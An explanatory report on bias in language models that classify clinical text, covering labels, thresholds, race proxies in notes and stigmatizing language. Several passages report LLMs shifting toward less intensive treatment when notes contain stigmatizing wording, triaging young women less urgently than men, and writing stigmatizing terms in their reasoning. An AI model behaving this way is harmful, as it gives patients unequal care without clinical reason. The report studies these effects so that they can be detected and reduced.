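# Algorithmic bias in clinical language models that classify medical text

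## What clinical text classification is and what counts as bias

Clinical text classification is the automatic sorting of medical documents into fixed categories. The documents may be doctors' notes, discharge summaries or pathology reports, and the categories range from a yes or no ("housing problem", "no housing problem") to several hundred types of tumour. Language models, programs that learn patterns of wording from large collections of text, do a growing share of this sorting. A model can work well on average but less well for some groups of patients. A systematic difference between groups that has no clinical justification is usually called algorithmic bias.

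Hospitals want the sorting because much of what their staff know about a patient exists only as prose. American billing codes include a set for social circumstances, the Z codes, but clinicians seldom use them, according to *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system*, a study from July 2026. Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, took 226 passages from notes, nearly all of which mentioned housing, work, insurance or a similar matter, and looked for a billing code on the same subject within a week of the note. They found one for 11. (Some of the passages recorded good circumstances, such as adequate insurance, which call for no code, so the shortfall is somewhat smaller than it looks.)

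Four uses recur in the research:

- Cancer registries, which record every new cancer in a region, code pathology reports this way; slides from the US National Cancer Institute in 2024 list one model in production at 19 registries.
- Health systems search notes for social needs, such as unstable housing, that staff could do something about.
- Researchers are testing models that assign triage levels in emergency departments. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, published in February 2026, the best of seven models matched the physicians' level in 61.7% of 39,375 past cases.
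- Research teams pick out patients with a given disease or subtype, as in *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* (2026), where GPT-4 sorted patients with Crohn's disease by the course of their illness.

### From a note to an action

Suppose a nurse writes in a discharge note that a patient "has slept at her cousin's since the eviction in May". If the hospital's software files the note under "housing problem", the patient goes on a social worker's list and gets a call. Otherwise, the sentence stays in the note and doesn't prompt a call.

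An encoder classifier, the kind built on BERT or a similar model, learns to classify text in stages, starting with pretraining. Developers hide words in a very large body of text and adjust the model until it predicts them well. GatorTron, a clinical model of this kind, was pretrained on notes covering more than 2 million patients of the University of Florida's health system. Pretraining teaches a model to represent wording numerically, so that "eviction" and "homeless shelter" lie close together, but it doesn't teach the model any categories. *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2024) tested the pretrained GatorTron, with no further training, at British Columbia's cancer registry, where the task was to identify reports of tumours that the registry must record. GatorTron found 2% of them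 in a sample from 2021 and 86% in a sample from 2022, which amounts to guessing.

Developers introduce the categories by fine-tuning the model. They add a small layer on top, run labelled documents through the model, and adjust its internal numbers until the output matches the labels. In British Columbia, this took 40,000 labelled reports, after which the same model found 97% of the recordable tumours in both years.

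When a new note arrives, the software cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model turns these into a list of numbers, *h*. The added layer multiplies them by its learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b* and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

The note counts as a housing problem if *p* reaches a threshold that people choose. If the note about the cousin scores 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 puts the patient on the social worker's list and a threshold of 0.8 leaves her off it. Toh, Kongkamol and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Application of Deep Learning Models for Case Finding*, worked with smaller neural networks at a Thai hospital and chose the threshold that gave the largest margin between cases rightly flagged and non-cases wrongly flagged. Gondara and colleagues instead started from the registry's target of finding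 98% of recordable tumours, which was based on the accuracy of its human registrars. They met it by running two fine-tuned models and keeping any report that either one flagged. The two models have been in daily use together since January 2024.

Many encoders also accept only 512 tokens at a time, so a remark about housing near the end of a long discharge summary can be cut off before classification. Llama 3.1, a general large language model (LLM), accepts up to 128,000 tokens, according to *Integrating Text and Time-Series into (Large) Language Models to Predict Medical Outcomes* (2025).

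A prompted classifier doesn't need a labelled training set. The developer describes the categories in words and asks a general LLM to choose among them. Wang and colleagues built one for notes at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, using seven OpenAI models up to GPT-5. In their procedure, a keyword search would first find the matching words in the nurse's sentence and extract them with 150 characters on either side. The LLM would then receive this passage with a prompt that assigned it a role, defined 7 social domains and their 23 subcategories, and gave step-by-step instructions to report only what is current, confirmed and about the patient herself. It would return a category name, which would reach the social worker by the same route.

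The prompt's wording acts as the threshold in that procedure, since no numerical one is set. Wang and colleagues wrote a strict version of the prompt that demanded explicit evidence, a liberal version that accepted whatever was reasonably likely from context, and a balanced one in between. The strict prompt alone found 87% of the true subcategories, and 90% of its answers were right. Accepting any answer that at least one of the three prompts produced raised the share of true subcategories found to 95% but lowered the share of right answers to 73%. A hospital that edits a sentence in its prompt may therefore move its threshold without knowing it.

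It is unsettled whether fine-tuned or prompted classifiers work better. Sakai and Lam (2026), in *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, reviewed 65 studies published up to the autumn of 2024 and counted 35 that relied on fine-tuning and 17 on prompting, though newer LLMs may well have shifted that balance. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) compares encoders of about 340 million parameters with LLMs of 70 billion on passages from clinical notes, and favours fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues judge their prompted models comparable to the fine-tuned ones in earlier work on social needs, but caution that the categories and notes differed between studies. For bias, how a classifier is built matters more than which kind performs better. An encoder classifier picks up any slant in its labelled notes, while a prompted classifier,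 which isn't trained on such notes, relies on associations the LLM learned from its general training text.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 notes through a classifier to find patients who lack secure housing. Careful human reading shows that 100 of the patients do. The classifier flags 120 notes, 80 of them correctly.

| | Housing insecurity | No housing insecurity | Total |
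|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags, here 40 of 900, or 0.044. Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flagged notes that are true cases, here 80 of 120, or 0.67. Accuracy is 94% in this example, but a program that flagged no notes would still reach 90%, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier detects a rare condition.

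Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a classifier for Kentucky's cancer registry that differed in how heavily training penalised each kind of error, and tested them on about 418,000 reports. With no extra weighting, the classifier missed 2.4% of the reports that the registry needed and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the rest. The version they chose missed 0.3% and wrongly flagged 9.7%, which meant roughly 20,000 more reports for staff to read and some 3,200 fewer misses. The team had decided beforehand to accept the lowest miss rate that kept false flags under 10%, a rule that depended on their judgement about staff time and missed cancers rather than on a formula.

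A classifier can have a high PPV but very low recall. *Performance of 4 Methods to Assess Health-Related Social Needs*, a comparison from August 2025, included software that searched notes for housing instability. The software was right in 86% of the cases it flagged, but it flagged very few people. Across the five needs in the study, its overall score was between 0.51 and 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A social worker who met only the flagged patients would have thought the software was excellent, because they would not have seen the patients it missed.

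### Two forms of bias

AI research has no agreed definition of bias. Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025) compare several in *Bias by Design?*. One covers any systematic difference between prediction and truth that may harm "all or some patients", so a model that failed everyone equally would count as biased. Another requires that an algorithm benefit or disadvantage some people more than others "without a justified reason". This report uses a definition closer to the second, which requires a difference between groups that has no clinical reason.

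Bias in this sense takes two forms. In one, the classifier makes more errors for one group. Suppose the 1,000 notes above come in equal halves from two groups of patients, with 50 true cases in each, and the classifier finds 45 cases in the first group and 35 in the second. Overall recall is still 0.80, but it is 0.90 for one group and 0.70 for the other, a recall gap of 0.20 that the overall figure conceals. (Which error rates ought to be equal is a dispute of its own, about fairness criteria.)

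In the other form of bias, the model's answer changes with the description of the patient even though the clinical facts stay the same. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three LLMs the same neurological symptoms and found that the models referred young women to the emergency room less often than men of the same age.

A classifier can show either form of bias without the other, so testing for one does not rule out the other. If nurses on one ward write "undomiciled" where others write "homeless", a model whose output doesn't depend on who the patient is can still miss more homeless patients on that ward. A model that changes its answers when the patient's sex changes may still make as many mistakes for men as for women.

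Some differences in how often a classifier flags men and women are justified. Men are about twice as likely as women to develop Parkinson's disease, according to research that Arias-Duart and colleagues cite. Given notes from equal numbers of men and women, a classifier that flags twice as many men for Parkinson's may be correct. But if it found 90% of the men who have the disease and 70% of the women who do, men's higher risk would not justify the difference in recall, because recall is measured only among people who have the disease.

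Bias is harder to judge in triage because the diagnosis is still unknown when the model classifies the text. Sex and age do change the odds of particular illnesses, and a doctor would be wrong to ignore them. But a milder illness being common in young women does not by itself make a dangerous one less likely in a particular young woman. Only evidence about the dangerous illness can justify a different urgency rating.

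Deleting every sign of the patient's group from the text does not solve the problem. *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing* (Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to remove the most gendered words from clinical notes. This removed "he" and "she", but also the medical terms "prostate", "hysterectomy" and "osteoporosis".

### Why errors in classification matter

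Anadria and colleagues separate harms of representation, where software repeats a stigma or stereotype, from harms of allocation, where it denies a group some resource. Classifiers can do both, but the second is especially easy to overlook because people review the reports that are wrongly flagged, not the ones that are missed. Before British Columbia's cancer registry adopted language models, its registrars read about 127,000 reports a year that older rule-based software had flagged, and found that about 38,000 had been flagged wrongly. They did not review the reports that the software had set aside in the same way. The language models receive only the reports that the older software flags, so their 98% recall does not account for cancers that software missed. The registry tuned the older software to miss fewer than 1% of cases, but that figure does not show whether the missed cases were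 spread evenly across patients.

Kentucky's registry had a worse version of the problem. Until November 2023, a third party filtered its pathology reports with a program whose workings the registry could not inspect. The registry never received the rejected reports, so it could not have measured recall for any group of patients. It now receives unfiltered reports from most facilities and runs its own filter, so it can check the reports that the filter rejects. Reviewers read 243 of these and found nothing the registry needed.

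A biased classifier can also affect far more reports than a biased registrar, who handles only some of the reports and whose colleagues may catch the errors. British Columbia's laboratories send the registry 855,000 reports a year, and a single classifier applies the same bias to every report it receives. Cost is no barrier to wider use, since Wang and colleagues put the price of classifying one passage with a small OpenAI model at less than one US cent.

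The categories that classifiers assign are then used for other purposes. Health systems and policymakers use cancer registry data to work out who gets which cancer and how they fare, as *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, a June 2026 study, explains. Lists of patients with a given disease are used in trial recruitment, decision support and hospital quality reports, according to *SHREC*, a February 2026 paper on building such lists with LLMs. One classifier's output can also help train another. Hands and colleagues trained their Kentucky model partly on reports that a Seattle model had already selected, and acknowledge that its performance is not entirely independent of the earlier model.

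When a classifier misses more cases in one group than in another, its output can show a difference between the groups that doesn't exist. In the two groups of 500 patients above, 10% of each lacked secure housing. If the 40 false flags also split evenly, the classifier flags 65 people in the first group and 55 in the second. An analyst who receives only the flags will report housing insecurity at 13% and 11%, and a health system that divides its housing budget in proportion to those figures will send less to the group whose cases the classifier missed more often.

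## How clinical notes differ between patient groups

A classifier works only with what staff wrote down, and their notes on two patients with the same problem can differ in content and tone. Differences between patient groups may therefore be in the text before anyone trains a model on it.

Some differences between patient groups' notes reflect illness. Sickle cell disease is more common among Black Americans, so the word "sickle" appears more often in their notes. Other differences reflect the care patients receive. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang et al., 2022) cites research in which Black patients with acute pain were about 30% less likely than White patients to get a painkiller in emergency care, so fewer of their notes would record one being given. Notes also depend on what staff notice, since a nurse who overlooks a bruise on dark skin will not record it. Tone varies too, as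 when one doctor writes that a patient "reports" pain and another that he "claims" it. A classifier receives only the text, which doesn't show whether a difference comes from a medical condition, an oversight or prejudice.

### Predicting race from notes without race words

Adam and colleagues tested how well a patient's race can be inferred from clinical notes that don't mention it. They used nursing notes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (about 669,000 notes on 28,000 patients) and Columbia University Medical Center in New York (3.6 million notes on 30,000 patients). All the patients identified as Black or White. The team deleted explicit mentions of race, such as "African-American", "Black", "Caucasian" and "White". From the Columbia notes, which still contained personal details, they also removed area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names that could indicate race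 indirectly.

The researchers then trained models to predict race from the remaining text. Most of the models were simple even for 2022, counting how often each word occurred and ignoring word order. The best reached an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Here, AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen White patient. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. An earlier attempt on Boston notes had reached only 0.62, but it put everyone who was not White into a single group.

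Differences in illness explain part of this result. "Sickle", "asthma" and the abbreviation for high blood pressure all pointed to Black patients. But among patients with diabetes, the AUC was still 0.80 in Boston and 0.76 in New York, so the models must have used more than the diagnosis. Some other clues were religious or cultural, such as "baptist" and "bible" for Black patients and "kosher" and "russian" for White patients.

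The differences in words about skin are more worrying. "Reddened", "pale" and "ecchymotic" (bruised) were associated with White patients, although there is no clinical reason for bruising to be rarer in Black patients. Adam and colleagues suspect that nurses miss some of these signs on darker skin, but they cannot prove it with their data. If they are right, a classifier that searches notes for skin damage would miss some Black patients who have it, even if it read every note perfectly. Checking its answers against the notes would not reveal these misses, because the signs were never recorded.

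The tone of the notes also differed, though less clearly. At Columbia, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. In Boston, "difficult" was more common in Black patients' notes, partly because of the phrase "difficult stick", which describes veins that are hard to reach with a needle. One of the models, an encoder pretrained on scientific papers, associated praise with White patients. When the team added "Loving and caring, independent with cares" to an excerpt about a Black patient's family visit, the model's prediction of the patient's race changed from Black to White.

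Adam and colleagues tested whether the result depended on a few words by removing the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes. The AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.73, still far above chance. A word that is slightly more common in one group's notes is almost no help by itself, but a model can combine thousands of such words. Deleting more of them would also remove medical information, since "asthma" and "sickle" were among the most predictive. Anadria and colleagues describe the same problem with gendered words.

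Human readers did not pick up these clues. Adam and colleagues showed ten of the redacted Boston notes, half of them about Black patients, to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. The physicians described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses, and when they said they had "some idea", they were right only 40% of the time.

The contrast between physicians and models is weaker than it first appears. The team deliberately chose four notes that a model had classified correctly, four that it had got wrong and two on which it was unsure, so the model would have scored about 50% on the same ten. The best models also worked from all of a patient's notes together. The survey does show that physicians can't see race in a redacted note, which limits what a human reviewer can catch. If a hospital's software highlights the words behind each decision,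 a reviewer who sees "reddened" or "husband" highlighted has no obvious reason to suspect that the word is a proxy for race.

### How a treatment gap passes through redacted notes

A model that can infer race does not necessarily treat anyone unfairly. Adam and colleagues ran a simulation to find out what happens when such a model learns from unfair decisions. It combined real notes with invented treatments:

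1. They took the redacted notes of all 2,014 Black adults in the Boston data and of an equal number of White adults.
2. They assigned half of the patients, at random, a condition that called for treatment, such as acute pain. It was equally common in both groups.
3. They gave the treatment to more of the eligible White patients than of the eligible Black patients. A 10% gap meant, for example, that 80% of the White patients and 70% of the Black patients received it.
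4. They trained a word-counting model on four fifths of the patients to predict who had received the treatment. The model had the notes and knew who had the condition, but it was never given anyone's race.
5. They compared the model's recommendations for Black and White patients in the remaining fifth, and repeated the exercise 100 times for each size of gap.

A 10% gap in the training data produced a gap of about 3% in the recommendations, and a 30% gap produced one of nearly 10%. The condition had been assigned to patients at random, so the notes contained no medical reason to treat one eligible patient rather than another, and the only useful information in them was any clues to patients' race.

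A simplified calculation shows why only part of the gap came through. Let *q* be the probability, judged from the notes alone, that an eligible patient is White. With treatment rates of 80% and 70%, the best prediction of whether that patient was treated is

0.80*q* + 0.70(1 − *q*) = 0.70 + 0.10*q*

If *q* averages 0.65 for White patients and 0.35 for Black patients, the average predictions are 0.765 and 0.735, a gap of 3 points. With the same values of *q*, a 30-point gap would shrink to 9 points. These averages are illustrative, but they roughly match the simulation. The share of the gap that passes into the recommendations ranges from none, if the notes reveal nothing about race, to all of it, if they reveal race perfectly.

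The simulation shows that models can pick up bias this way, but it doesn't measure how much they do in practice. Real treatment decisions also depend on symptoms described in the notes, which could weaken or strengthen the effect of race. Any text classifier whose labels are less accurate for one group has the same risk, because it can learn the bias in the labels from clues that nobody thought to delete.

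### Stigmatizing language and whom it describes

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine only tone, specifically stigmatizing language, which casts doubt or blame on a patient. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, divide it into doubt, blame and maligning, which covers insults and stereotypes. In one of their examples of doubt, a patient "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'", where a neutral note would record that he still has 10/10 pain. An example of blame is calling a patient "noncompliant" with his medication when he had trouble getting to the pharmacy.

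Physicians who read a note containing stigmatizing language formed a worse opinion of the patient and treated pain less aggressively, according to research cited in Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*.

The reported frequency of stigmatizing language depends on whose notes researchers read and what they count. Chen and colleagues quote rates of 42.8% to 59.1% for admission notes, consultation notes and discharge summaries, but these come from a study of patients with substance use disorder. Clinicians often use such language about this group, so the rates probably overstate the problem for hospital patients in general.

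Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, compared 754 patient notes from Beth Israel, the Boston hospital in the race study. Of these, 366 were about gender-expansive patients, meaning transgender, nonbinary and other people whose gender falls outside the usual two categories. Two coders found stigmatizing language in 62% of those notes and 26% of the others. Much of it was misgendering, such as calling a transgender woman "he". Excluding misgendering, the figure for gender-expansive patients was 42%, and their odds of having a stigmatizing note were still about twice those of other patients after adjustment for age, race and language.

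Among patients who were not gender-expansive, the coders also found stigmatizing language more often in notes about Black patients (26 of 54, or 48%) than in notes about White patients (62 of 280, or 22%).

Two features of the study may inflate the gap for gender-expansive patients. Xue and colleagues found their notes by searching for words such as "transgender", so they mostly had notes in which staff had chosen to discuss gender. They also did not adjust for diagnosis, and their examples of stigmatizing language include "Pt agitated". If one group came to hospital more often in a psychiatric crisis, some of the difference would reflect illness. (Negative wording may also influence diagnoses, including schizophrenia, that later serve as labels.)

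Stigmatizing wording affects language models much as it affects physicians. Huang and colleagues wrote fictional cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, and had nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose among four treatment options for each. They inserted between 1 and 21 stigmatizing phrases and left the vital signs and laboratory results unchanged. A single sentence shifted the choices towards less intensive care, and more sentences shifted them further. Expressions of doubt about the patient's symptoms had the largest effect on treatment choices.

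The wording of the notes also had far more influence than the patient's name, age, gender or race. A hospital that removes these details from its notes may therefore leave the stronger influence in place. The size of the harm is uncertain because the most comprehensive option received full marks, though it is not always the best care.

For each condition, Huang and colleagues took the model with the largest shift and had it rewrite the note in neutral terms before choosing a treatment. This helped less than letting the model reason more before it answered, which was itself only a partial remedy.

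### How well detectors work, and for whom

The alternative is a separate detector, which is itself a text classifier. Chen and colleagues compared several on 5,043 sentences from Beth Israel discharge summaries, each containing a suspect word such as "noncompliant" or "agitated". They scored each detector by F1, which combines recall and PPV in one number between 0 and 1 and is low if either is low. The best fine-tuned encoder reached 0.93 after training on 3,543 labelled sentences. Llama 3, a small general LLM, reached 0.90 with 32 labelled examples in its prompt. It found slightly more of the stigmatizing sentences than the encoder but raised more false alarms. Data-use rules excluded larger commercial models from the comparison, so current LLMs may well do better.

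These scores are limited evidence of performance on subtler stigma or whole notes, because every sentence contained a suspect word. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, a study published in April 2026, examined how an LLM's settings affect its performance. Errors were most common in long, clinically dense notes, where the models mistook neutral accounts of complex illness for judgmental language, according to George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased* (2026). Such a detector could raise more false alarms for groups with more complicated illnesses, even if staff wrote about everyone with equal respect.

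Chen and colleagues also checked whether their detectors worked equally well across patient groups. For the fine-tuned encoders, the largest recall gaps averaged 0.08 between age groups, 0.05 between racial groups and 0.04 between the sexes. For the prompted LLMs, no average exceeded 0.013. The prompted models therefore appear fairer, but the samples are small. The whole dataset has only 69 stigmatizing sentences about Asian patients, so a test set of 1,000 sentences contains about 14, and a single miss changes recall by about 0.07. In a group that small, chance alone would usually produce a gap wider than 0.013, which makes the prompted models' near-equal recall hard to trust.

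Xue and colleagues found much larger gaps for gender-expansive patients. Their rates, converted into numbers of notes, were as follows for their best detector and for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT:

| | Gender-expansive patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best detector: stigmatizing notes found | 35 of 45 | 17 of 20 |
| Best detector: neutral notes wrongly flagged | 7 of 27 | 6 of 59 |
| BERT: stigmatizing notes found | 37 of 45 | 13 of 20 |
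| BERT: neutral notes wrongly flagged | 14 of 27 | 5 of 59 |

The best detector missed a larger share of stigmatizing notes and wrongly flagged a larger share of neutral ones for gender-expansive patients than for other patients. BERT found more of the stigmatizing notes about gender-expansive patients, but only because it flagged most of their notes, including about half of the neutral ones. An auditor who relied on BERT would overestimate how often staff used stigmatizing language about these patients.

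Xue and colleagues then gave each group its own threshold. For the best detector, this cut the difference in false positive rates from 16 percentage points to 7, nearly closed the recall gap and changed overall accuracy by one note in 151. With so few notes, a handful of different decisions could change these results. The method also requires identifying which patients are gender-expansive, and the researchers did not trust the gender field in the hospital's records to do this.

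A detector may also perform much worse at another hospital. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, three clinicians labelled passages as stigmatizing, privileging (flattering) or neutral. The passages came from obstetric notes at Mount Sinai in New York and discharge summaries at Beth Israel in Boston. GatorTron, fine-tuned on the New York passages, had an F1 score of 0.96 on other passages from the same source and 0.66 on the Boston passages. Llama 3.3, prompted with the word to judge but no labelled examples, scored 0.78 on the New York passages and 0.60 on the Boston ones.

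The same word can have different meanings in different specialties. In the obstetric notes, "difficult" could describe the extraction of a baby, which is neutral. In the Boston notes, it appeared in "difficult historian", a disparaging term for a patient who gives a confusing account of his illness. A model that learned from obstetric notes that "difficult" is usually harmless would miss the insult. The clinicians also judged 27% of the Boston passages stigmatizing, compared with 19% of those from New York.

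The researchers attribute the drop mainly to specialty rather than to the hospital, because a model trained on Boston's mixture of specialties had a smaller drop when tested in New York, from 0.80 to 0.71. But the hospital and the specialty both changed in each direction, so the comparison can't separate their effects. General familiarity with the second hospital's prose did not seem to help much, since performance dropped even though GatorTron's pretraining text had included Beth Israel notes, according to Chen and colleagues.

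Even within one hospital, a detector may work less well for some groups of patients than for others. Xue and colleagues applied an earlier detector, whose training text included other Beth Israel notes, without training it further. It performed well for most patients but missed a larger share of the stigmatizing notes about gender-expansive patients. A hospital that wants to use such a tool should first label a sample of its own notes, with enough from each group to measure recall for that group. Much of the research on tone relies on notes from Beth Israel, so its results may also not hold at other hospitals.

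### Generated text that returns to the record

Language models can also write stigmatizing language themselves. In August 2026, Yang, Gu and colleagues posted a medRxiv preprint about the text that LLMs generate while reasoning before answering. Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026), a summary of the same title, gives the main results. The team ran 107 models on 35 tasks based on real clinical text and used an automatic detector to search the reasoning for such language.

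The tasks appear to come from BRIDGE, a benchmark built from clinical records. Jie Yang of Harvard Medical School, a co-author of the preprint, planned to present BRIDGE and an analysis of stigmatizing language in the same talk, according to the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA). The benchmark includes triage, information extraction and billing codes (Medical Economics, 2026), so it covers much of the work hospitals want classifiers to do.

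Stigmatizing terms appeared in 84% of the 3,745 combinations of model and task, but the rates within those combinations were usually low. They averaged 2.35% for models designed to reason at length and 1.70% for the others, with a maximum of 33%. More troublingly, in about a fifth of the combinations the output was more stigmatizing than the patient notes it was based on. Detectors make mistakes on dense clinical text, as the work on settings found, and even a few false alarms would matter at rates near 2%.

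Combinations with more stigmatizing language also tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.30). Yesil Science treats the lower accuracy as a direct result of bias, but a correlation can't establish that. Weak models may both use more stigmatizing language and answer less accurately, and some tasks may lead to both problems.

Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, argue that multiple-choice tests of how models regard people with psychological conditions miss stigmatizing language in a model's intermediate reasoning, so they examine that reasoning instead. Yang, Gu and colleagues reduced stigmatizing terms by up to 92% with better prompts, without loss of clinical performance. This is encouraging for the text models write, but stigma may still affect their decisions, since Huang and colleagues found that stigmatizing notes influenced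 treatment choices even after the models had tried to clean them up.

A model's reasoning text can enter the patient's record if a hospital stores it beside the category the model chose, or if an LLM uses it to draft a summary. If the software discards the text, it does no harm to later readers. For example, a nurse might record a negative drug test, and the draft summary might then describe the patient as "clean", a word Mass General Brigham lists as stigmatizing because it implies moral purity. A busy doctor might sign the summary, and the next doctor might copy the sentence into a new note.

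Staff type only about 18% of the text in inpatient progress notes by hand and import or copy most of the rest, according to research that Chen and colleagues cite. A single phrase can therefore appear in many notes and look like the independent judgement of several people. If the hospital later fine-tunes a classifier on those notes, the model learns from every copy. A prompted classifier is affected even without training, because its input will include the phrase the next time someone runs it on the patient's record.

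*Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, a 2026 study of addiction care, warns that generated notes and summaries could spread harmful wording in this way now that the major suppliers of record systems can build LLMs into their products. None of these studies traced a generated phrase from a model's output into the training data of a later model, so nobody yet knows how often this happens. Hospitals could make it measurable by marking the sentences that a model drafted. Without such marks, a team collecting notes to train its next classifier can't distinguish clinicians' own wording from the output of an earlier model.

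## How the choice of label builds in bias

An encoder classifier learns to reproduce its training labels, right or wrong. Developers of prompted classifiers also use labels to compare prompts and measure errors. If the labels are wrong more often for one group of patients, an encoder classifier can learn those errors, and test scores for either type of classifier may not reveal them.

Many labels are proxy labels, which stand in for something harder to record, as a billing code does for an illness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* therefore has developers check, before building a model, whether what they plan to predict is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes.

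### How labels can hide missed cases

Suppose a hospital treats two groups of 1,000 patients, and 200 patients in each group lack secure housing. Staff enter a housing code for 80% of those patients in the first group and 50% in the second. A developer uses the codes as labels and trains a classifier that reproduces them perfectly.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 200 |
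| Cases with a code | 160 | 100 |
| Cases the classifier flags | 160 | 100 |
| Recall scored against the codes | 100% | 100% |
| Recall scored against the truth | 80% | 50% |

The classifier misses 40 people in the first group and 100 in the second, but a test that treats the codes as the right answers shows no recall gap. The same test would penalise a better classifier that found all 200 cases in each group. That classifier would appear to raise 40 false alarms in the first group and 100 in the second, so its PPV would be 80% in the first and 50% in the second. A developer who relied on these scores would choose the classifier that copied the codes.

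Real classifiers rarely copy their labels exactly, and their output can be better or worse than the labels. Suppose the notes describe all 400 cases in similar words that never appear in other patients' notes. If nothing in the text indicates the patient's group, the best score for each case is the overall share with a code, 260 of 400, or 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 would then catch every case, including those that staff never coded. But the text may reveal the group, as Adam and colleagues found it often does for race. The scores would then be 0.80 for the first group and 0.50 for the second. A threshold of 0.6 would flag every case in the first group and none in the second, a much wider gap than the one in the labels.

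### Cost as a proxy for illness

The best-known example of a biased proxy label comes from insurance claims data, not text. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as additional appointments and dedicated nurses. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the label it predicted was the total cost of each patient's care in the following year. Its inputs were age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, treatments, medications and past costs, but not race.

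The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital with their health. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

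The software predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups, so a test against its own label would have shown little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which made them look healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference in spending to several causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

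In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients near the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. No software could be expected to achieve this, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year that the software had to predict.

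They then trained three new models in the same way on the same kinds of data, changing only the label. For the patients in the top 3% of scores, the table shows their share of each outcome and how many of them were Black.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
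| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each label produced a usable model, but the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled between the first label and the last. Doctors could consult the scores and decide whom to enrol, but their review had done much less to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced.

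The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with one that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced this excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. The new label didn't require using race as an input or changing the type of model.

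### Billing codes

Billing codes are convenient labels for a text classifier because hospitals already have millions of them. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, a systematic review, found that codes for illnesses usually identified patients without a condition correctly, but the share of true cases they captured differed substantially between studies. Codes for social circumstances are much less complete.

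In *Physician explanation of Z-coded homelessness in medicaid claims*, Enich, Tiderington and Cantor (2025) studied 724,463 hospital claims from 2016 for New Jersey patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Staff had entered the homelessness code on about 1% of the claims. The rate was 13.4 per 1,000 claims for White patients, 10.4 for Black patients and 7.6 for Hispanic patients, although Black people were the largest group in the state's homeless population.

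The researchers also linked the claims to records of homeless services. People who had used these services accounted for 18.4% of Black patients' claims and 12.9% of White patients' claims, even though Black patients' claims were less likely to have a homelessness code. The service records measure homelessness imperfectly, since they cover three years and include people who were only at risk of it. But they make it unlikely that the lower coding rate for Black patients reflects less need.

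Addiction made an even larger difference. Patients with a substance use diagnosis were about three times as likely as others to appear in the service records, but their claims were about 24 times as likely to carry the homelessness code. A classifier trained on these codes could learn to treat signs of addiction as signs of homelessness and miss people who had lost their homes for other reasons.

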